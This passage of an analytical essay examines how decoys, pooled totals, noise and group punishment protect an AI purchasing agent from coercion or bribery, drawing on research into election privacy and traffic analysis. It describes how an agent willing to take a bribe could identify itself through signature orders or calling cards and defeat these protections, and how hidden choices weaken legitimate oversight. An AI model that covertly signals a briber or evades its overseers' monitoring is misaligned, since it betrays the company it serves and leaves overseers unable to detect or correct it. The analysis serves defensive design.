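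Finally, the buyer needs people with decoys to care only about money. If one of them chooses A out of civic duty, the buyer loses that district but can go to another. Gersbach and colleagues also describe a simpler menu for a population without districts, in which the buyer pays nothing for option A if too many people choose it. One person with a decoy can make that version fail.

Suppose a company runs ten agents that look alike from outside. One decides which bid wins, and the other nine are decoys. A bidder could offer all ten a menu of rewards, but the company can instruct the decoys always to choose the option meant for the real decision-maker. The decoys have no private interest in the payment, so the bidder can't identify the decision-maker from the agents' choices. This defense fails if the bidder can influence the agents individually, or if the agents start to value the rewards for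 themselves. Gersbach and colleagues mention a similar case, buying a secret from a group in which only one person knows it, but leave it to future research.

### What does a decoy purchase cost?

An empty ballot costs almost nothing because the count cancels it before it can affect anyone. A decoy purchase takes goods off a shelf.

Suppose the distributor shows the bidder every order for the bidder's product, without customers' names, and other customers rarely order it. The company's agent makes one real purchase a month, from either the bidder or a rival. To hide its choice, the agent also orders the bidder's product a random number of times, nine on average, and returns the goods from these decoy orders. The geometric rule then gives a d of 0.1.

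If each decoy costs 0.5 in shipping and handling, the company spends 4.5 a month on nine decoys. Obeying a threat would cost it 10, so the decoys can save at most 10, and only in a month when someone makes a threat. They are worth buying only if threats occur in at least 45% of months. If threats occurred in one month out of twenty, each decoy would have to cost less than about 0.06.

Decoys also cause problems for other people. The distributor has to process nine returns a month, the bidder may increase production to meet demand that doesn't exist, and another customer may find the product sold out.

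The returns also reveal the decoys. A bidder who sees the returns can subtract them from the orders, which raises d back to 1. The company could keep the goods instead, but then it would be buying nine orders a month from the supplier it was trying to avoid, and the bidder would sell far more than if the agent had obeyed.

A company can also have its agent place a decoy only when someone makes a threat. The agent orders from the bidder as told, buys what it needs from the rival, and later returns the first order. At first the bidder can't distinguish this from obedience. This looks cheaper, at 0.5 per threat, but the company needs other returns to hide that one among. KTV-Helios has the same problem when a coerced voter cancels a ballot, and solves it by hiding the cancellation among empty ballots from a trustee.

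A distributor could act as the trustee by sending the bidder notices of orders that don't exist and secretly canceling them. This would mean lying to a supplier, and it would usually be unnecessary, because a distributor that can cancel orders in secret can also report only the total. Elections don't have this option if they publish individual ballots so that anyone can check the count. Decoys make the most sense when individual records have to be visible.

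Other decoy actions have similar side effects. A fake meeting request takes up someone's afternoon, a fake message accepting an offer may create an obligation, and a fake software release may break something. Decoys are safer for the steps before a decision. An agent can use a little computing time to open every supplier's file each month, whichever supplier it is considering. It can also ask every supplier for a quote, although the suppliers then spend time on quotes the company may not need. These decoys hide which supplier the agent is considering, but not which one wins the order.

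## How well does a group hide one member's choice?

The company has to pay for decoy orders and send the goods back. A *pool* of other customers can hide the company agent's choice for free, as long as the bidder sees only the total of everyone's orders.

Suppose the distributor tells the bidder only how many units of its product customers bought that month. The company's agent buys either one unit or none. Another 64 customers each independently buy one unit with probability one half. The bidder's best test is whether the total reaches 33. That takes 32 of the other customers if the agent buys and 33 if it doesn't, so the agent's choice changes the result only when exactly 32 of the others buy. This happens 9.9% of the time, so d is 0.099.

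With N other customers, the chance of an even split is about √(2/(πN)), so

d ≈ 0.8/√N.

The last column of the table applies the condition for threats to an agent whose cost of obeying is 10. (The figures for purchasing in this section are original arithmetic.)

| Other customers | d | Smallest threat that could work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 27 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 51 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 101 |
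| 400 | 0.04 | 251 |
| 6,400 | 0.01 | 1,003 |

Sixty-four other customers are just enough to defeat a threat of 100. But d falls slowly as the pool grows, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many customers.

The agent's order still adds one full unit to the total, and the company gets the product its agent picked, so obeying still causes a loss of 10. In the weighted lottery for contracts, the noise reduced both that loss and d.

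Elections involve the same choice between adding noise to the result and relying on other voters for cover. Randomizing the published outcome protects voters but can name the wrong winner in a close race. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such methods need a nontrivial margin of victory to get the winner right with high probability. *How Private Is Your Voting?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) argues that this noise is usually unnecessary, because an observer's uncertainty about everyone else's vote already gives reasonable privacy. It proves that d for one vote in a published count shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, assuming that people vote independently and that the observer has no other information about them.

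Liu and colleagues also show that announcing only the winner usually reveals far less. In a two-candidate race, d then falls exponentially with the number of voters unless the expected vote share is exactly at the winning threshold. For example, if 100 other people each vote "yes" with probability 0.6, d for one more vote is 0.08 when officials publish the count and 0.01 when they publish only the winner. That vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result, so if the count is public, a threat about an eighth as large as the voter's stake in the result is enough to change the vote.

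Pooling protects less well against bribes. With 64 other customers, a bidder that pays whenever the total reaches 33 must spend 55 on average to buy the agent's cooperation. If it instead paid only when the total reached 41, it would have to promise about 740, but it would pay so rarely that its average cost would fall to 22.

### When is a pool smaller than it looks?

The value of d depends on how much the other customers' total varies from the bidder's point of view. If that total roughly follows a bell curve, d is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so a d of 0.1 needs a standard deviation of about 4 units. Customers who always buy the product, or never do, add nothing to the standard deviation. If each of the 64 bought with probability 0.1, d would be 0.17.

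Rare choices are hard to hide even in a large pool. Liu and colleagues find that when officials publish a count for every option, d depends on how many people choose the two options in question. Suppose the distributor serves 1,000 other customers, but only 1% buy the bidder's product and 1% buy the rival's. The pool then hides a choice between the two about as well as 20 customers would, with a d of 0.18. A large order is also harder to hide. If the agent were choosing whether to buy ten units while the other 64 customers each bought one or none, d would be about 0.79.

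Anything the bidder learns about particular customers shrinks the pool further. If the bidder learns what 48 of the 64 ordered, only 16 still provide cover, and d rises to 0.20.

### Vote buying in Colombia

Colombia adopted an official secret ballot in 1991, but vote buying is still common. Rueda (2017), in *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation*, argues that this is because the authorities publish results for each polling station. Brokers, who buy votes for candidates, can make future payments depend on a station's result, but this influences voters only if the station is small. Using reports from election monitors and citizens as well as survey data, Rueda finds more vote buying in places with smaller stations.

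Small polling stations are common in rural areas, which may have more vote buying for other reasons. To isolate the effect of station size, Rueda used a rule that limits the number of voters per station. Average station size drops sharply when a municipality has just enough voters to need another station. With a limit of 400, for example, a municipality with 800 registered voters needs two stations of 400, while one with 801 needs three of 267. The two municipalities should otherwise be similar.

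ivDiag, a statistical software package, includes a tutorial that reruns one of Rueda's regressions on 4,352 observations from 1,098 municipalities. A simple regression of citizens' reports on station size gives a coefficient of −0.68. When the tutorial uses only the variation in size that the rule predicts, the coefficient is −0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.26 to −0.70.

Rueda and Ruiz (2020), in *Political Agency, Election Quality, and Corruption*, used the same rule to study whether vote buying leads to corruption in office. They measured vote buying by the number of complaints about it filed with the attorney general's regional offices in the 2003 and 2007 elections. Halving the station size predicted by the rule was associated with roughly a fifth more complaints (converted from their coefficient of −0.29 on a logarithmic scale). The coefficient was somewhat smaller, at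 −0.22, and less precise among the 479 observations within 40 voters of a threshold. They found no sign that politicians had padded the voter rolls to get more stations, and municipalities on either side of a threshold had similar observed characteristics.

Complaints are an imperfect measure, since there were only 0.027 per 1,000 people even though 16% of survey respondents said someone had offered them a bribe for their vote. Only about 1% said someone had threatened them to make them vote for a particular candidate, so the Colombian evidence is mainly about bribes.

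This evidence is compatible with the arithmetic for pools, because a vote that is unlikely to decide the election is cheap to buy even when d is low. In a station with 400 other voters who are evenly split, d for one voter is only 0.04. That is well below the target for the purchasing agent, but that target assumed a loss of 10 from obeying.

Rueda and Ruiz mention a rival explanation, in which parties use station results to check whether their brokers did the work they were paid for. A broker who delivers 50 of 400 votes is easy to detect, with a d of about 0.99 if the other voters are evenly split. Rueda's 2017 analysis instead favors the explanation that brokers use the totals to keep voters in line.

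*Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?* (Rueda, Grossman and Ge, 2025), a broader study of how 123 low- and middle-income countries published election results from 2000 to 2020, doesn't find the same pattern. More detailed results were not associated with more clientelism, the exchange of favors for political support. Corrupt politicians may see detailed results even when the public doesn't, in which case publishing only totals wouldn't protect voters. Similarly, a bidder with a contact at the distributor can get around the pool. The study measured correlations across countries, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison at Colombia's thresholds.

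Publishing only totals also has a drawback, because outsiders can check a national total only if they can see the numbers that went into it. Rueda and colleagues found fewer counting irregularities in countries that moved to publishing much more detailed results. The difference was equal to 56% of the average on an expert-based index.

### Rewarding or punishing the whole group

A coercer who can't tell which member disobeyed can punish all of them. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) analyzes the corresponding problem for an employer who sees only a team's total output. In its model, each member cares only about their own pay and effort, and effort alone determines output.

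*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a detailed proof that if a team must divide everything it produces among its members, no way of dividing it can get everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so each member's pay has to fall by enough to deter that member from slacking. With n members, the pay cuts must total about n times the lost output, but a team that shares out everything can cut pay only by the amount it lost.

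Someone outside the team can deter slacking by withholding more pay than the team's shortfall was worth. Each member gets a bonus large enough to make their effort worthwhile if the team reaches its target, and nothing if it falls short. As long as the others do their part, a member who slacks loses the whole bonus.

A coercer is in the outsider's position. Suppose the bidder tells all 65 customers' agents that it will inflict a loss of 11 on each customer unless all 65 buy its product. An agent that expects the other 64 to obey knows that refusing would trigger the punishment, so it obeys to spare its customer the loss. The other customers' choices no longer vary, so they can't hide this agent's choice. A threat against this agent alone would have needed to be about nine times as large.

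*A Capture Theory of Committees* finds that an outsider trying to sway a committee prefers threats to bribes. If everyone obeys, the outsider never has to carry out a threat, but would have to pay every promised bribe.

However, the scheme works only if the agents expect one another to obey. If an agent thinks that even one other customer will refuse, it expects to be punished whatever it does, so it has no reason to comply. Mistakes also weaken the scheme. If each of the others fails to buy 5% of the time despite trying to obey, the bidder's best rule is to punish everyone when fewer than 62 units sell. The threat then has to be 44, and the bidder would punish all 65 customers about 40% of the time even if they all tried to obey.

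These problems suggest that a larger pool is safer, as does research on employment. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. But a coercer could also use the "massacre" contract from Rasmusen (1987), *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, which punishes every member but one when the result is poor. If members dislike risk, this contract can induce the best level of effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that divides the whole output.

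### Paying for the final result

If a group makes one decision together, an outsider may not need to know who voted for it. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) models an outsider who wants a committee to approve something all its members oppose.

Suppose three companies buy jointly, each with an agent on a committee that decides by majority vote. Each company loses 10 if the worse bid wins. If votes are public, the bidder can promise every agent a penny for voting "yes", plus 10 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each agent then reasons as follows:

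- If the other two vote the same way, my vote changes nothing, so I should take the penny.
- If the other two split, my vote decides the result, but the bidder will cover the loss of 10.

All three vote "yes". No single vote is decisive, so the bidder pays three pennies for a decision that costs the companies 30. Dal Bó's 2004 working paper shows that this works for a committee of any size under any voting rule except unanimity. It assumes that the bidder sees every vote and can commit to its promises, that members care about the result but not about how they voted, and that they can't make binding agreements with one another.

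Secret ballots rule out this scheme, because the bidder can't tell whose vote was decisive. It can still promise two of the three agents slightly more than 10 each if its bid wins. Both then want the bid to win and vote for it, even though the bidder never learns how anyone voted. The bidder has to compensate a majority, so by Dal Bó's formula the cost is 20 for three members and 330 for 65. A bidder who stands to make 50 from the contract would bribe the small committee but not the large one.

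If the committee publishes its vote count, the bidder could also tie payments to the count. Dal Bó found that such schemes can in theory bring the bidder's cost back to almost nothing. However, they are complicated, the bidder would have to announce them publicly, and they can fail if members vote at random. The committee can avoid the risk by announcing only the winner.

Requiring a unanimous vote also defeats the cheap scheme, because every "yes" is then decisive and the bidder has to compensate everyone. But it lets a single member block any purchase, and an approval reveals that everyone voted "yes". Dal Bó considers a compromise in which members first vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for a particular decision. If any one member can impose unanimity, the bidder has to cover the whole committee's losses.

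### Copies of one AI model

The calculation for 64 other customers assumed that they choose independently and that the bidder can't predict their choices. Both assumptions may fail if all the customers' agents run on the same model.

Suppose the bidder's product and the rival's are equally likely to look like the better buy each month, and each of the 64 copies picks the better-looking one 95% of the time. Each copy still buys the bidder's product half the time overall. But in any given month, almost all of them buy it or almost none do. The total stays close to one of two values, so an extra unit is easier to notice.

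| How the other 64 customers choose | d | Other customers needed for a d of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.10 | 64 |
| 95% pick the better-looking product | 0.23 | about 340 |
| 99% pick the better-looking product | 0.53 | about 1,600 |
| All pick the better-looking product | 1 | no number is enough |

In the last row, a total of 1 or 64 means that one customer chose differently from all the others. If the bidder has threatened only one customer, it knows which one chose differently.

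Agreement this close is plausible for at least some behavior. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 nearly always made threats when told to, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always refused. Agents choosing between bids would probably differ more, because their customers have different needs and budgets.

A bidder can also test an AI agent by running the same model itself, which it can't do with a person. If it knows which model the customers use and can guess their instructions, it can see which product the model picks. Giving the agents different instructions doesn't help if the bidder knows those too. The bidder still can't predict the randomness in the model's output, and it may not know other relevant facts, such as how much stock each customer has left. Customers could add variation by using different models, or by having their agents choose at random between nearly equal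 bids, which would lose them little.

Copies of a model are also likely to respond alike to the same threat. This helps a bidder who demands that all 65 customers buy its product, because a single refusal would ruin the scheme and a pool of copies may not produce one. But if the model reliably refuses, the threat fails against every copy.

The same similarity might protect a committee of copies from Dal Bó's cheap bribe. The bribe works because each member treats the other votes as fixed. A copy that expected the others to reach the same conclusion would compare a unanimous "yes", where it gains a penny but loses 10, with a unanimous "no", where it loses nothing. It is uncertain whether current models would reason this way under pressure, and a committee that relies on its members reasoning alike is in effect a single decision-maker with several votes.

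### What does the pool cost its other members?

A member that refuses a threat may bring punishment on everyone else. Suppose the bidder will inflict a loss of 100 on each of the 65 customers whenever fewer than 33 units sell, and the other 64 choose independently as before. The bidder then punishes everyone 45% of the time if the company's agent obeys and 55% of the time if it refuses. Refusing is barely worthwhile for the company, because it saves 10 and adds slightly less than 10 to its expected loss from punishment. But refusing adds about 640 to the combined expected losses of the other customers, who have no say in the decision and may not know about the threat.

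The bidder has reasons not to do this, since it would be attacking its own customers and paying for 65 smear campaigns. A coercer with no business to lose might be more willing to do it.

Other customers may also weaken the pool by proving what they ordered, either to escape suspicion or to persuade the bidder to leave them alone. Each one that does so makes the remaining members easier to identify. If 48 of the 64 show their orders, a threat of about 50 is enough to sway the company's agent. To prevent this, the distributor would have to give customers deniable proofs of their orders instead of ordinary receipts.

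## What if the observer keeps watching, or the agent wants to be identified?

A d of 0.1 protects a single purchase, but a bidder who keeps watching can combine many weak clues. Suppose the bidder's sales through the distributor rise in 55% of months if the company's agent obeys and 45% if it refuses. Over 270 months, the bidder should see about 149 rises after obedience and 122 after refusal. If it uses 135 as the cutoff, it will misjudge either kind of agent about 5% of the time.

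| Months observed | d for the whole period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.68 |
| 270 | 0.90 |

(Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.) Collecting 270 monthly figures takes more than 22 years, but an agent that makes 30 purchases a day, each visible to the bidder, would supply 270 observations in nine days.

How much repeated observation weakens the defense depends on whether the observations all concern one decision. Suppose the agent signs a standing order for a year, and obeying costs the company 10 in total. The bidder gets twelve chances to check the same choice, so a threat of 38 is enough, rather than 100. If the agent chooses again every month and loses 10 each time it obeys, a year of obedience costs 120. A single threat at the end of the year then has to be about 450, which is still much less than twelve monthly threats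 of 100. This assumes that the agent plans the whole year in advance. A year-end bribe would also be cheaper, averaging about 240 compared with 660 for twelve monthly bribes.

### Why the shape of the noise matters

Some kinds of noise stop hiding behavior after far fewer observations than others. The geometric rule for decoy ballots in KTV-Helios can also give a d of 0.1, but it leaves 10% of abstainers with an empty row, which no voter has. For someone who always abstains, the chance of never having an empty row in 29 elections is 0.9^29, or just under 5%. An observer therefore needs about 29 elections to tell regular abstainers from regular voters, compared with 270 observations for the sales figures.

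Statisticians explain the gap with the *squared Hellinger distance*. You calculate it by multiplying the two probabilities of each outcome, taking the square root, adding up the results and subtracting the sum from 1. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the standard rule that the number of observations needed to bring the sum of the two error rates below a fixed level, such as 10%, is 1 divided by this distance, up to a constant factor.

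| Type of noise | Squared Hellinger distance at d = 0.1 | Observations needed at d = 0.1 | Observations needed at d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (45% against 55%) | 0.005 | 270 | 27,000 |
| Geometric decoys | 0.051 | 29 | 300 |

With symmetric noise, cutting d by a factor of ten means the observer needs a hundred times as many observations, but only ten times as many if one outcome reveals the agent. A company that expects a patient observer should therefore remove such revealing outcomes before lowering d further. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the rule to observers who consider one kind of error worse than the other, such as a coercer who loses money whenever it punishes an obedient agent.

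False records can also slow an observer down. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that for some pairs of distributions, a slight increase in the share of corrupted observations greatly increases the number of observations needed to tell the two apart. A test designed for slightly less corruption than there is can fail completely. But they prove this with specially chosen examples, and a very small amount of corruption makes little difference, so a company can't rely on a few false records to protect its agent.

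Under differential privacy, the privacy losses of separate releases add up, according to slides from NIST, the US standards institute. The monthly sales figures each have an ε of 0.2, so ten of them have a total ε of 2, which allows a d of up to 0.76. The actual d after ten months is only 0.24, because the rule also has to cover less favorable kinds of noise. The rule sets no limit on d for geometric decoys, which have no finite ε.

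### Disclosure attacks on anonymous messages

Some attacks on anonymous messaging exploit repetition. In an *intersection attack*, the observer makes a list of possible recipients for each message Alice sends, then looks for people who appear on every list. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) notes that one list is usually too noisy to identify anyone, but each further list can only shrink the set of candidates. If every bystander has a 50% chance of appearing on each list, ten messages reduce 1,000 bystanders to about one.

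*Progressive Pruning* (Döpmann, Weisenseel and Tschorsch, 2024) adds a counting rule, under which someone who received one message can't be the partner of someone who sent ten, even if the timing fits all ten. Whoever sends more than everyone else therefore has no anonymity left. In the paper's simulations with 2,000 senders, long streams of messages provided cover for shorter ones but lost their own. The busiest purchasing agent at a distributor would likewise protect the other customers better than itself. In the paper's model, how much a delay varies matters but its length doesn't, because an observer can subtract a constant delay.

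In the *statistical disclosure attack*, the observer averages over many rounds to estimate how often Alice writes to each person, instead of using strict elimination. According to *Statistical Disclosure* (2017), Danezis proposed it as a more efficient version of an attack by Agrawal and Kesdogan that required solving a very hard computational problem. *A Least Squares Approach to the Static Traffic Analysis* (2019) describes a refinement that first estimates everyone else's behavior from rounds in which Alice sent nothing.

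A bidder could do the same by comparing its sales between periods when the company's agent contacted the distributor and periods when it did not. If the bidder learned the other customers' average this way, it would need about 170 totals to detect one unit per period among 64 customers who each buy with probability one half.

Automatic replies make these attacks much faster. The messaging service Signal has a "sealed sender" feature that hides a message's sender from Signal's own servers. The servers still see who receives the message, and the recipient's phone automatically returns a delivery receipt, typically within about 1.5 seconds. *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) shows how the servers could use these receipts to identify the sender. If Alice sends Bob several messages, the servers could list who receives something shortly after each one. Other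 people appear on the list by chance, but Alice appears every time because Bob's phone sends her receipts. In the paper's models, as few as five messages were enough to link the two. An order confirmation could expose a purchasing agent in the same way.

Martiny and colleagues propose that Alice open an anonymous mailbox under a new, temporary identity and receive Bob's replies there, so that the servers can't connect the replies to her permanent account. They estimate that preventing abuse of such mailboxes would cost about $40 a month if ten million were opened each day. A distributor could similarly give each order a new customer number. This would stop a bidder from connecting a customer's orders by number, but it wouldn't hinder a bidder who sees only total sales and so doesn't use the numbers.

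### Defenses against repeated observation

A company can limit how many of its agent's actions outsiders see. In differential privacy, a *privacy filter* enforces this kind of limit. Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, describe one that starts with a fixed budget of ε, subtracts the ε each answer uses and refuses any request that would exceed what is left. A company that wants a total ε of 0.2 could allow ten observable actions at 0.02 each, then move the agent's work to a channel the bidder can't see. The stopping rule mustn't depend on what the agent chose, because then the stop itself would give the bidder a clue.

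Some messaging systems already stop when repetition becomes dangerous. Karaoke, for example, ends a conversation if it detects that messages have gone missing, according to *Echomix* (2025). *Echomix* also acknowledges that little can be done about two people who tend to be online at the same time, unless they change their habits.

Combining orders reduces the number of observations, but it can raise d. If the company garbles each record regardless of order size, one annual order has a d of 0.1, compared with 0.27 for twelve monthly ones. In the pool of 64 customers, however, ordering twelve units in one month has a d of 0.86, compared with about 0.33 for ordering one unit a month for a year. Publishing only annual sales wouldn't help much, because the total would still include all twelve units.

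The company can also reuse the noise. The bidder can average out noise that is drawn anew every month, but if the company draws it once and repeats the same noisy answer all year, the later records give the bidder no new information and d stays at 0.1. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) studies a more flexible version, in which several people receive the same statistic at different levels of accuracy and the repeated releases cause no extra loss of privacy.

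Reusing the same noise can expose the agent if its choice changes. Suppose an election system gave a voter four decoy ballots every time. If the voter's total grew from four ballots to five, anyone could see that the person had started voting. A bidder who saw the purchasing record before making a threat could likewise learn from a later change. Reused noise therefore suits a standing choice that the agent made before anyone started watching.

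### When the agent wants to be recognized

So far the agent has wanted to hide from the outsider. An agent that values a bribe wants to be identified, because it gets paid only if the briber can tell that it cooperated. Keeler and Smyth make the same distinction in elections between a coerced voter, who acts under pressure, and a vote seller, who takes part willingly and needs a way to show the buyer how they voted. Both may produce evidence on demand, but the coerced voter will fake it if possible, while the seller will look for evidence that nobody could fake.

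*Expanding the Toolbox*, by Finogina, Herranz and Rønne, shows how a willing voter can defeat a system that was supposed to leave no proof of how anyone voted. In a *Benaloh challenge*, the voting device commits to an encrypted ballot, and the voter then decides whether to cast it or audit it. An audit reveals the random number used to encrypt the ballot, which proves what the ballot says. But an audited ballot can't be cast, so the audit gives nobody proof of a ballot that counts.

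The voter can get around this by posting each commitment on a blockchain before deciding. If the next block starts with a 1, the voter casts the ballot. If it starts with a 0, the voter audits the ballot and publishes the result. Nobody can predict the next block, so a voter who encrypted a different candidate has a 50% chance of having to reveal it. A buyer or coercer can demand this procedure, and can catch 90% of cheaters by making the signal for casting rarer, but each voter then needs about ten attempts to vote.

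Finogina and colleagues also consider hardware that hides a secret key from its own user. This threatens deniable proofs, which depend on the agent being able to fake them. If the agent creates the proof inside hardware whose key it can't read, it can't fake one, so the proof convinces everyone. An AI agent could probably do this more easily than a voter in a booth, since the agent is software that could run inside such hardware, but its company would normally have to allow this.

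### Signature actions

An agent can also identify itself through details that don't matter to the outcome. Suppose the purchasing agent can choose among ten order sizes, five delivery days and eight times of day, which make 400 combinations. A briber can name one, such as 137 units for Thursday delivery, ordered at 3 p.m. If honest orders are spread evenly, the chance that one matches by accident is 1 in 400, and d is almost 1.

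Election researchers call this a signature attack or Italian attack. It works best on ballots that ask voters to rank many candidates. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) describes a vote buyer who tells a voter to put the buyer's candidate first, followed by unpopular candidates in a particular order. Anyone who can see the completed ballots, such as a party's election observer, can then look for that order.

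Williams, Baltz and Stewart (2024), in *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections*, worked out when voters can mark their ballots so that a vote buyer can recognize them in instant-runoff elections, where officials repeatedly eliminate a candidate and transfer that candidate's ballots to the next choice on each. The lower rankings on a ballot count only if its first choice has been eliminated, so voters can use them as a signature without hurting the buyer's candidate. Voters could also use an agreed pattern of choices in minor contests on a long ballot, but those choices would count as real votes.

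Ten candidates ran for mayor of Oakland in 2022, and about 125,000 people voted. Williams and colleagues imagined a buyer who wants 1,500 votes, each with a unique ranking. They assumed that officials publish every ranking, including skipped positions, though Oakland publishes much less. They also assumed that voters are equally likely to choose any ranking, which makes unique rankings look harder to use as signatures than they probably are.

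| Candidates each voter can rank | Possible rankings | Votes to buy for 1,500 unique signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the actual rule) | 63,590 | 10,710 |
| 10 (a proposed change) | 234,662,230 | 1,501 |

Williams and colleagues simulated buying random rankings in San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election, which had six candidates, and found that more than 95% of them matched no real ballot. Most elections are safer, because voters leave fewer rankings unused that could serve as signatures. In the median of 36 instant-runoff elections, the researchers estimated that voters would use almost 98% of possible rankings. They found no evidence that anyone has used the scheme in countries with instant-runoff elections, but they cite a report that something similar may have happened in Italian villages.

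Officials can make signatures harder to use by letting voters rank fewer candidates, by not publishing which positions voters skipped, or by withholding results for small areas. Limiting the rankings can change who wins, and the other two measures make results less transparent. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) proposes revealing only a random sample of ballots, large enough to confirm the result with the desired confidence. A voter whose signature is missing can then say that the sample left it out.

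Revealing only a sample of ballots helps more against threats than against bribes. If officials reveal 10% of ballots, d for a unique signature falls from 1 to 0.1. But a buyer who pays only for signatures that appear in the sample spends no more on average than if every ballot were public.

A signature proves that the agent obeyed only if it is part of the act the bidder wants. An unwilling agent can open the bidder's catalog at 3:40 on Thursday, as asked, and still buy from the rival. If the signature is instead the size of the order placed with the bidder, the agent can't give it without buying from the bidder.

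### How better privacy can help a coercer

A company might try to prevent signatures by making its agent's normal behavior more uniform. This can go wrong, as it does in the ThreeBallot variant described by Küsters and Müller. In an election between A and B, each voter marks their preferred candidate on two slips and the other candidate on a third. The voter takes home a copy of one slip as a receipt. The system then separates the slips and publishes them all.

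In the variant, honest voters always keep the slip with both names marked, so no one can tell from their receipts how they voted. But a coercer who wants votes for B can demand a receipt with only B marked.

| Voter | Receipt | Second slip | Third slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, votes for A | A and B | A | Blank |
| Honest, votes for B | A and B | B | Blank |
| Obeys the coercer, votes for B | B | A and B | Blank |
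| Shows the demanded receipt, votes for A | B | A | A |

Everyone except a disobedient voter produces a blank slip. In an election with 1,000 voters, the coercer counts 1,000 blanks if everyone obeys and 999 if one voter disobeys, so d is 1.

In the original ThreeBallot, voters place their marks at random, and a third of them produce no blank slip. Among 999 honest voters, the number of blanks has a standard deviation of about 15, so d for one missing blank is only about 0.03. But a receipt can hint at how someone voted. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2011), in *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, found the same conflict in a variant that other researchers had proposed to improve privacy. The variant made receipts independent of the vote but lowered coercion resistance.

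Uniform purchases would likewise make an unusual order stand out more. The company has to make unusual orders either impossible or common enough that one more attracts no attention.

### Calling cards

The signatures described so far require the briber to approach particular agents and assign each one a pattern. Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016), in *The Ring of Gyges*, describe how a smart contract could reward whoever causes an outcome, without knowing in advance who that will be. Their mechanism relies on a *calling card*, an unpredictable detail of a planned act:

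1. Someone offers a reward through a smart contract, for example for defacing a particular website.
2. A person who plans to do it chooses a calling card, such as a long random string to display on the page, and posts a sealed commitment to it.
3. Afterwards, that person reveals the card. The contract checks a trusted data feed to confirm that the act took place and that the card matches, then pays.

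The commitment has to come before the act, so nobody can claim the reward just by reading about what happened. The person offering the reward needs no further contact with anyone, which makes them harder to trace. Juels and colleagues noted that suitable data feeds were still at an early stage. They suggested letting an authority or group of participants remove criminal contracts, but weren't sure cryptocurrency users would accept this.

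A bidder could offer the same deal to all 65 customers' agents. One of them might commit in advance to ordering 137 units at a particular time, then place the order and claim the reward. To claim credit for somebody else's order, an agent would have to guess the details beforehand. Pooling stops agents from identifying themselves this way only if individual orders stay hidden, because the bidder can't match a monthly total to an agent's commitment.

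### What still works against a willing agent?

An agent that wants to be identified won't use any protection it can switch off. If it draws its own random delays, it can choose a delay that the briber will recognize. If it places its own decoys, it can skip them or use them as a code.

| Defense | Agent that wants to hide | Agent that wants to be recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, delays or decoys under the agent's control | Can work | Fails |
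| Noise or delays that someone else adds after the agent's choice | Can work | Can work |
| Pool that shows only totals | Can work | Can work if the company limits order size |
| Deniable proof | Can work | Fails if the agent can use outside commitments or sealed hardware |
| Fixed order sizes and times | Prevents unusual demands | Removes most signatures |

If someone else adds the randomness, they have to add it after the agent chooses. Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, explains why, using a scheme that gives each voter a random number. The receipt shows this number beside the chosen candidate and other voters' numbers beside the rest. If voters see their number before choosing, a coercer can tell them to vote for A if it is even and B if it is odd. In an election between A and B, a voter who does the opposite has a 50% chance of getting a receipt with an odd number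 beside A and an even one beside B, which proves disobedience. Gat accepts this risk and draws the number before the vote, because a dishonest machine that draws it afterward may know when it can safely cheat.

The distributor could add the delay after the purchasing agent has committed to an order. The agent then can't use the time the order appears as a precise signature. But the company has to trust the distributor, which a briber could also approach.

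Limiting what the agent can choose removes patterns that could identify it. The company's software can set the order size, delivery day and ordering time, and leave the agent to choose only the supplier. In a pool, the size limit is essential, because a large order stands out in the total. The company also has to restrict the agent's messages, because the agent can post a sealed commitment in advance and use it to identify itself through any choice it still has.

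Even with these limits, a briber can pay for the outcome itself. If the agent can still choose the supplier, the bidder can promise it a reward whenever the bidder's sales rise. But without a signature, the bidder also has to pay for rises the agent didn't cause, which can make the bribe several times as expensive.

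## What do legitimate overseers lose?

A company that hides its agent's choice from a bidder may also hide it from itself. The distinguishability d depends on what an observer can see. If the company sees only what the bidder sees, d is the same for both, and the company's penalties and rewards weaken as much as the bidder's threats and bribes.

Suppose the company rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor, which could earn 10 per order by secretly steering it to a supplier the vendor favors. The company can deter this with a fine, but only if d times the fine is at least 10. The table compares full visibility with a case where a bad result follows 55% of steered orders and 45% of honest ones. (Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

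| | d = 1 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fine that deters steering | 10 | 100 |
| Average cost of a bonus that deters steering | 10 | 55 |
| Chance that the vendor steered an order with a bad result, if the company put it at 5% beforehand | 100% | 6% |
| Orders the company must observe to judge the vendor with 5% errors | 1 | 270 |

If each steered order costs the company 10, it could lose 2,700 before it has enough evidence to replace the vendor. The company can still estimate how often agents in a large group misbehave, as an employer can from garbled complaints, but it won't know which agent to correct.

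The company may be worse off than a coercer who faces the same d. A coercer can make up for poor information with a bigger threat, while contracts and courts limit what a company can fine a vendor. A coercer may also care less about punishing the innocent.

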